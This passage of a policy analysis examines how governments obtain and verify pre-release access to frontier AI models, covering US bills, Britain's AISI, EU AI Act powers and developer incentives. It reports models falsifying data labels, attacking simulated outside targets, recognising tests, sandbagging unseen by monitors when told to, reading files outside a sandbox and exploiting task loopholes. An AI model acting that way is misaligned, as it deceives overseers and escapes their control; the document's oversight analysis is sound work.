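Trahan's change makes the bill a weaker inducement, because a company that accepted federal audits in return for a single rulebook would still have to follow any stricter state law. States have good reason to want the change, because the original bill would prevent them from responding to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

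Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, wrote the SAFE AI Act outline. They were still seeking comments on the bill's text when they published the outline, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Mark Warner uses the same short name for a separate proposal, under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models. Warner's proposal sounds closer to government access, though much would depend on whether NIST tested models before or after release.

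Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if there were a near-term risk that it would kill or gravely hurt over 50 people, or do damage worth over $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a danger to Commerce, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In the payoff table, each developer gains $100 million if a law makes both wait, which gives a company a reason to ask for rules that would bind it. Anthropic also has an interest in writing the law itself, and requiring a judge's approval would have protected it from an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

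That protection also affects rivals' incentives, because an order that halts one company's model sends customers to the others. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that officials could use a broad power to shut down models against companies they dislike. It favours a clear numerical threshold and a hearing before a judge, while accepting that these safeguards would slow the response to a real emergency. The threshold may be less clear in practice, because nobody can measure in advance how many people a model will help to kill. The judge would still have to weigh experts' forecasts.

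The November elections improved the chances of a law but did not make one likely. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If all of them backed a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably attainable but expects an override to be hard unless supporters weaken the rules considerably. Supporters could also attach testing rules to a bill the president needs, as members of both parties are trying to do with chip export controls and the annual defence bill.

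### Small, foreign and open-weight developers

Common terms can favour large companies. A month's delay that barely affects a company with dozens of products could exhaust a start-up's cash, and both would need lawyers and secure facilities. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, says inconsistent state laws cost smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of a state. His argument supports having one set of rules instead of fifty, but even one set could be expensive for a small developer.

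The main proposals deal with this by exempting small companies. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, on which its draft bill builds, applies only if the developer also has annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These thresholds are easy to check, but a small company could stay below them and still produce a dangerous model, for instance by training someone else's open weights further. A short capability screening test, paid for by the government, would catch more of these cases. It would also let small developers tell customers that the government had examined their models, an advantage that otherwise goes to their larger competitors.

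Foreign developers are a harder problem because American terms don't require them to wait. Suppose they take $2 million a day from each of the two invented developers during the 30-day window. Each signatory loses $60 million and still comes out $40 million ahead. At $4 million a day, each would lose $120 million, and neither would sign. If a 14-day test found the same faults, that loss would fall to $56 million and signing would pay again. As foreign models improve, a government that wants its own developers to cooperate will probably have to test faster or offer them more.

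Chinese open-weight models already attract some American technology companies because they are inexpensive and flexible, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Can Meta's New AI Model Muse Glimmer Beat Chinese Rivals?* (2026), which relays a New York Post report. On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer with open weights and said it would soon release the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2. Mark Zuckerberg argued at the time that American developers face restrictions that their foreign competitors do not, particularly on training data.

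The concern about competition has merit, but the August framework's exemption for open models creates a bad incentive, because an American developer can avoid the 30-day review by publishing its model's weights. Congress could apply the same review period to open and closed models from American developers, though a Chinese company could still publish its own weights while the American developers waited.

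## Bargaining from outside the developer's home country

An American developer has far more to lose by angering the US government than by disappointing any other. Other governments that want to test its models therefore bargain from a weak position. Few have a law that could make the company hand over a model, and the US government can tell it to withhold one it was willing to share.

Britain offers developers skilled testers and discretion, while the European Union requires them to answer its regulators' questions as a condition of selling in its market.

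### The home state's veto

In the compliance condition, Britain's $S$ is zero because it has no penalty to impose, so a developer will agree to a British test only if the benefits cover the costs. In an invented example, the test costs a company $20 million in staff time and delay, exposes it to $30 million in expected losses from leaks and later demands, and saves it $80 million by finding faults early. The company's net gain is $30 million, so it agrees without pressure.

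Now suppose its home state asks it to hold the model back. Let $v$ be the loss the company expects if it ignores that request. The condition becomes

$$c + r + v - b \leq (p - g)S$$

where $p$, $g$ and $S$ describe the outside state's penalty. If the company sees a 10% chance that its own government will respond with a $3 billion penalty, $v$ is $300 million and the left side rises to $270 million. Better testers could not make up that difference. The outside state would need a large penalty of its own, or it would have to persuade the home state to drop the request.

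Washington used this influence several times in 2026. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic in the spring not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Officials seemed worried about misuse and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the US government and more customers. In June, Britain sought an exemption from the ban on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, but The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Washington refused.

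### Britain's record from 2023 to mid-2026

In June 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. It was unclear what they had agreed to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). More companies joined at the Bletchley summit that November. By April 2024, according to press reports, most leading developers had still not let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. None of them had clearly broken a promise, because nobody had fixed a date or named a model.

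Access improved over the following months. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said AISI ran a pre-deployment test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released in June 2024 (Jackson quotes his post). By September 2025, Anthropic was describing much deeper cooperation, in which government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, in configurations the public never saw, along with internal security information. Their findings led to changes in Anthropic's defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

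By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and found ways around the safeguards of all of them, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). That total doesn't show how many it tested before release, and the government rarely discloses this. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models early, and he replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

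Britain's standing was probably highest in spring 2026. AISI was the only organisation outside the United States among the 40 or so that first received Mythos from Anthropic in April, according to the Slovak outlet Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

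Developers had good reasons to cooperate. AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, its pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, and testing bodies in other countries, including the United States, use its free evaluation software, Inspect. AISI also can't fine anyone or block a launch, so a company risks less by showing it a fault. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI therefore relies on goodwill, which they no longer consider certain.

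### The US-first request of September 2026

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving AISI access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to US and foreign partners.

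At first it seemed that this might be one company's decision. AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, as a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, also wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint.

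On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard). Kelly connects the request to the models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. If that is right, AISI had already missed the chance to test them before release.

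The White House said it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A model that is very good at finding software flaws will find them in American government networks, and officials would want to repair those first. That justifies a head start of a few weeks but not an indefinite hold.

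The claim that this was existing policy is harder to assess. Bloomberg called the request a change, but AISI's earlier tests don't prove it was one, because the US government may have seen those models first too. Commerce had tested Fable 5 before release, and OpenAI had submitted Astra for American review. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the June executive order had also offered the US government a preview before any other trusted partner.

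A rule that the United States goes first doesn't have to end British pre-deployment access. If the US review ends on 1 September and the public launch is on 1 November, AISI could still have two months of access before the launch, but it would have none if the review ends on launch day. Britain therefore has more reason to negotiate over the gap between the review and the launch than over who goes first.

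British officials played down the request in public and stressed that the two governments were working closely together. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations, proposing Britain as an "honest broker" and AISI as a leader in global AI safety. Trump had dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

Outside commentators were blunter, even before the White House's role became public. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", arguing that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thought an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth". Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, which is unrelated to model testing. His complaint suggests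 that an outside state's other disputes with the home state's politicians may hurt its bargaining position.

### Access restored

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

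Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer, because Anthropic had released it almost six weeks before the reversal.

The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, but in his speech he credited conversations between ministers and technology executives at a recent summit with King Charles III (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Neither government has announced what Britain offered in return, if anything. In the invented example, Britain solved its problem by getting $v$ back to zero, since it could never have matched $300 million with better testing. But it gained no new leverage over Washington or the companies. Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will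 last.

The best evidence of renewed access came on 1 December, when AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Both completed Zero Energy, a simulated attack on the network of a fictional research company. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

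AISI tested OpenAI's models without their usual safeguards, so it must have had a reduced-safeguard version. That is more than many governments could expect even from a company in their own country. AISI planned to run the test on other companies' models too, but until it does, the December results are evidence only of its relationship with OpenAI.

### What the EU can demand, step by step

The EU's AI Act binds a foreign developer that places a general-purpose model on the European market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Enforcement can go through five steps:

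1. **Notification.** The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. **Information request (Article 91).** The Commission can ask for the documents the Act requires and for anything else it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information, set a deadline and warn of fines.
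3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
4. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a corrective measure. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

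The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with revenue of $36 billion, 3% is $1.08 billion. If such a company believes that refusing the EU would raise its chance of the maximum fine by 20 percentage points, the EU's leverage is $216 million. That would be enough to obtain many things the company merely finds annoying, but it is less than the $270 million needed in the invented example to outweigh an objection from Washington.

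The Act is also much more useful for getting information around or after a release than for getting a model beforehand. Some of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

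| What the EU can obtain | When | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk threshold | Within two weeks, even if release is months away | The Act |
| A report on the model's risks, test results and safeguards | By the day of its EU release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report on time | The Code |
| Documents and answers to questions | After release; disputed before it | Article 91 |
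| Access to test the model | After release; disputed before it | Article 92 |
| A first report on a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the developer learns of it, depending on the harm | The Code; the Act requires a report "without undue delay" |

A developer that has signed the Code must therefore evaluate a model before it goes on sale in Europe, but regulators might not see the results until launch day. The Code does not give them time to run their own tests before launch.

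### The first requests under the Act

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that under the rules for AI systems, companies may decline to answer a simple request but not a formal decision. However, it treats Article 91 requests to model developers as binding in any case.

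One group of requests covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among them. AISI probably could not have obtained answers from so many developers through voluntary requests.

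OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their agents' break-ins before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The AI Office judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both of them requests about the incidents, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If their formal answers are also insufficient, the AI Office can move on to an evaluation. By early December, there was no public sign that it had done so.

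Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because its duties apply to models on the European market and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running an unreleased model. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, argues that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Her argument makes practical sense for a model that the company later sells in Europe, since it can hardly assess the risks of a launch without starting before it. The argument is much weaker for a model that a company uses only internally or offers only to Americans. If the courts reject it, a developer could avoid an EU evaluation by keeping its most dangerous model off the European market.

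### Five months without Mythos

The size of the EU's market gave it little leverage to obtain Mythos, because Anthropic was in no hurry to sell the model there. Anthropic left European institutions off its first access list in April. After weeks of talks and a meeting in San Francisco, it offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access in late May. According to Info.sk, the two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. A developer might reasonably want to see how well its model finds flaws in real networks, but the arrangement would have let a foreign company see the EU's weaknesses.

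The American export controls then interrupted the talks. ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the offer, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The agency did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days before the Commission's announcement. ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*.

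ENISA got its access by agreement, as AISI did, and not through an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission had no enforcement powers for most of those months. Britain had tested Mythos five months earlier without a law requiring Anthropic to give it access, so expertise and an existing relationship seem to have mattered more to Anthropic than access to 27 national markets. Neither Britain's expertise nor the EU's market was enough to secure access to Mythos 5.1.

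### What else outsiders could try

The most promising option is for governments to pool their demands. Suppose five states each want to run the invented test. The first test costs the developer $50 million and finds faults, which is worth $80 million to the developer. Later tests mostly find the same faults. If each costs another $50 million but adds only $20 million in benefits, the developer will agree to one test and refuse the other four. A single joint test that costs $60 million and provides $100 million in benefits would leave the developer $40 million ahead, and all five governments would get the results.

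Countries can also pool their threats. If other countries could add $60 million in expected lost sales to the EU's $216 million, the total would just exceed the $270 million needed to outweigh Washington's objection. But Washington could respond by increasing its own pressure, and companies would then face pressure from both sides.

Some of the groundwork for joint bargaining exists. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said the country would work with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). The AI Security Institute says it agreed the next month to share research findings with its Australian counterpart. Sharing findings is a much smaller step than refusing to negotiate separately. Britain would give up some of its privileged position by bargaining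 jointly, while states with no access have much less to lose. Britain might also fear that Washington would treat a common front as an attempt to regulate American technology from abroad.

Reciprocal testing is difficult for a country with few models to offer. Britain has no major developer of its own, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company. Britain does have testers, and the American testing centre is small. AISI could offer to run tests that the American centre lacks the staff for and give the US government the results first. This would address the stated American concern about securing its own systems, but it would also make AISI partly a contractor for the US government, which would be hard to reconcile with Burnham's hope of being an honest broker.

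Computing power might be worth more to a developer. In the spring, the White House worried that Anthropic had too little of it to serve additional Mythos users, so a state with spare data centres could offer capacity in exchange for access. Britain's £1.1 billion AI hardware plan, however, is modest by the standards of American cloud companies. Europe could in theory threaten to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines. But carrying out that threat would harm European industry and invite retaliation far beyond AI, so few officials in Washington would believe it in a dispute over testing.

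A British statute would give AISI's requests some force with a company that is merely reluctant to share its model. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). But if the US government had forbidden a company to share its model, the company would have to break one country's rules or stay out of Britain, and it would probably stay out. British hospitals and banks would then go without the model, while attackers elsewhere might still get it.

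The cheapest option is to rely on American results. The AI Security Institute lists an April 2024 agreement for the British and American institutes to test models jointly and share access to them. That agreement didn't prevent the request of September 2026. The American centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations, and its mandate includes guarding American companies against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. It may still share honest findings, but an ally that receives only a summary can't tell which tests the Americans skipped.

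For a small state with no testers, a summary is still better than nothing. The state could ask for the scores, the exact version tested and the dates, which Washington could easily provide. If it had even a few testers, it could repeat some of the unclassified tests once the model is on sale. If its scores differed widely from the American ones, it would have a reason to question the next summary before relying on it.

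## Checking that the access is real

A government that receives the model itself can check more than a government that relies on an ally's summary. But the developer may still provide less access than it appears to, and even when the developer is honest, the model's scores can mislead testers.

### Six ways to comply on paper

Suppose an agreement promises "access to the new model before release". A developer can keep that promise and still teach the testers very little.

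| What the developer does | Sign that reveals it | Contract term that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies an early or weaker version | The released model scores clearly higher on the same questions | Access to the launch candidate, and to a fresh copy if training continues |
| Allows too few days | Testers drop planned tests or can't repeat odd results | A minimum number of working days, counted from when the connection works |
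| Leaves safeguards on | The model refuses, or a filter cuts off answers, during capability tests | A named reduced-safeguard version and a list of every filter still running |
| Sets narrow query limits | Long tasks stop partway, or testers get only a few runs of each | A minimum number of runs and enough computing power for them |
| Selects the results it shares | Tests used on earlier models vanish, or scores arrive without the failed runs | A list of tests agreed in advance, with every run of each |
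| Changes the model after testing | Answers to a fixed set of questions shift after launch | Notice of changes and a right to retest |

The best proof that testers had the launch version is a matching hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights. Changing one number in the file changes the code. The weights usually stay on the developer's servers, so unless an auditor calculates the hash there, officials have to trust the developer's report of it. The hash doesn't cover the filters around the model, so the agreement has to list those separately.

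Product names are a poor guide to safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the technical report that accompanied their release, describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. The company also has a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. A government that asked for Mythos 5.1 by name could therefore receive a model that refuses some of its questions.

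Query limits matter most when testers are looking for something rare. If a model misbehaves in a share $f$ of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ independent runs is

$$1 - (1 - f)^N$$

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found Astra falsifying data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Testers limited to 100 runs would have had about a 16% chance of seeing this even once, and would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so almost any tester would have caught it.

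Some of these signs have innocent explanations. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. OpenAI revised its Astra card several times in September, once to correct medical benchmark scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. Officials should ask for the reason before they accuse anyone, and keep dated copies of what they received.

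Governments can reasonably ask for more than the public gets. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, a 2025 comparison of developers' reports, notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Anthropic redacts many of its measures of how much AI speeds up its own research because it considers them sensitive. A government worried about that risk could ask to read the unredacted version on the company's premises.

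### What outside testers received in two launches

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do without human help, assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to carry out AI research. For 10 business days, METR could send prompts to the model through an API and read the model's reasoning. Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

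METR said that most of its evidence for that conclusion came from Anthropic and that its own tests covered three tasks. It also used a source it could not disclose, and it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Ten days is enough to notice that a model performs much better or worse than the developer's scores suggest, but checking 212 scores would take far longer.

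Apollo had less time with Astra. It tested a near-final version for three days and could see the model's reasoning for two of them, and it was allowed to send large numbers of queries. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare some results with the older GPT-5.5. Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction, partly because the testing period was so short.

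Britain's AISI built a new test for Astra based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. It put the model in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. It warned that its tests covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour.

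To its credit, OpenAI published AISI's unflattering findings. Anthropic likewise disclosed that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files outside that environment. But each developer published the finding in its own document, and Anthropic itself rated the file-reading incident as low severity. According to an Associated Press report carried by La Nación, the companies can limit independent evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. A government agreement should therefore let testers publish at least the model version, the dates and the kind of access they had, even if the findings stay secret.

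### Why a good score may mislead

If test questions or close copies of them were in the training data, a score partly measures memory. METR found Mythos 5.1 markedly better than two earlier Claude models in a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for similar tasks. Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, and can also make it look better behaved. The usual remedy is to write new questions and keep them private, which is slow and expensive.

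Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. At its second-highest reasoning setting, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. OpenAI thinks that when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, its results can be treated much like leaked ones.

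More realistic tests help. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 real tasks from its staff's coding work, with another AI model simulating the software tools, and Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them. Astra's more serious misconduct was 53% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%, so expressed awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But this method catches only what a model writes down, and a model can change its behavior because it suspects a test without mentioning it.

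Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Astra often considered whether AISI's hacking exercise was a simulation, and sometimes spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly worked out that they were fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But AISI gave a good reason not to dismiss the result. In earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

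A model might also score low on purpose. OpenAI found that when it told Astra to underperform in tests, the model seemed able to do so without the company's monitors noticing. Because Astra was instructed to underperform, this isn't evidence that it hid abilities on its own initiative. Anthropic's internal monitoring found no deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. Still, a monitor that misses underperformance when a model is told to do it may also miss it when a model does it unprompted.

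A model can also get a high score by cheating. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that measures, among other things, how often models exploit loopholes in a task instead of completing it. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that checking whether an AI agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Anthropic argued in a November paper that tests based on one prompt, or on how often a model refuses, may not show how it behaves as a conversation develops (Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*).

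For these reasons, testers need the full record of each run, including the model's reasoning. They should also give more weight to success than to failure. A model that solves a fresh hacking problem has shown that it can, but one that fails may have lacked the time, the tools or the inclination.

### The state of the American testers

Spotting any of this takes skilled staff, and the US centre has few. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that CAISSI has a budget of $10 million (about an eighth of AISI's), has no permanent head and has stopped publishing assessments. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

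Other accounts broadly support the report. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the centre's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan. It said AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. This comparison and the report's both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" and that experts can easily earn more in the private sector. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the centre $20 million a year, thought it needed closer to $100 million (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

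The centre's leadership has been just as unstable. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that in October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

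Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who ordered the halt to publication in June, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Testing continued internally, and some officials saw the halt as a bid for more control over it. The report's sources are unnamed, but it supports the earlier account of the halt. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and called the work on AI a "whole-of-government effort" but didn't explain the decision.

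Developers or allies might have wanted to cite the announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The Wall Street Journal's sources say the White House ordered the removal. In August, Commerce also dropped its commitment to protect scientific findings from suppression, delay or alteration, according to a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter is mainly about economic and population statistics, but the policy covers Commerce's agencies generally, and CAISI is part of one of them.

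The centre's staff seem capable. Transformer describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and they found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Transformer also notes that the 2026 system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. That may be a sign of weaker testing, but a centre under orders not to publish may have found some that never reached a system card. The NSA also does much of the classified testing, and its capacity isn't public. Some people expect the move towards the White House to raise the centre's profile and perhaps its budget.

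AISI has a larger budget, but even a well-funded institute may struggle to write tests as fast as developers release models that pass them. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, quickly succeeded on AISI's hardest cyber test.

### What weak testers cost a government

Poor testing capacity lowers $b$, the developer's benefit from taking part, because overstretched testers find fewer faults. It can also raise $c$, the cost of complying. Suppose a centre can test only one model at a time and each test takes two weeks. If three developers submit models on the same day, the third waits four weeks, which leaves only two days of its 30-day window for testing. The developer must then delay its launch further or release a model that nobody has properly examined.

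Weak testers also make token compliance profitable. In another invented example, a proper test costs a developer $200 million in delay, while a token version with the filters on costs $40 million, so cheating saves $160 million. If the penalty for cheating is $600 million, the developer does better to cheat unless it thinks the chance of being caught is more than about 27%. A centre that can check only one delivery in ten won't deter it.

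A threat to punish outright refusal also becomes less credible, because officials lose little by backing down over access they couldn't have used. Developers can judge this from the centre's budget, which is public. OpenAI's support for a stronger centre may therefore have been either less or more generous than it looked, since a better tester would find more faults in OpenAI's models but would also make each week of delay worth more to the company.

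The cheapest improvement is probably to hire enough people to check what developers deliver, before buying anything more ambitious. A small team can compare versions, count runs and read a sample of logs. Independent assessors could do some of this too if the agreement gives them the same access.

### A checklist, applied to GPT-6 Astra

Officials can judge most deliveries with seven questions. The answers here concern AISI's access to Astra and come from the public record.

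| Question | Answer for AISI and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Did testing begin before public release? | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office |
| Did testers have the launch version? | Unclear; OpenAI calls Apollo's copy near-final but does not identify AISI's in its account of the alignment tests |
| Did they have enough time? | Unclear; the same account gives no number of days |
| Could they test with safeguards off? | Yes, for the cyber results AISI published in December |
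| Did they get enough runs, and the model's reasoning? | Largely; AISI ran about 500 simulations of each version of the hacking exercise and read the raw reasoning |
| Did unfavourable findings come out? | Yes, including the simulated attacks on outside targets |
| Did they test again when the model changed? | Yes, at least once; AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December |

This is fairly good evidence that Britain received real access. OpenAI could clarify both unclear answers by publishing a version number and two dates, which would not help an attacker.

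The US government's own review of Astra is much harder to judge because its details and findings remain unpublished. Congress and the public cannot check whether the reviewers did their work well.
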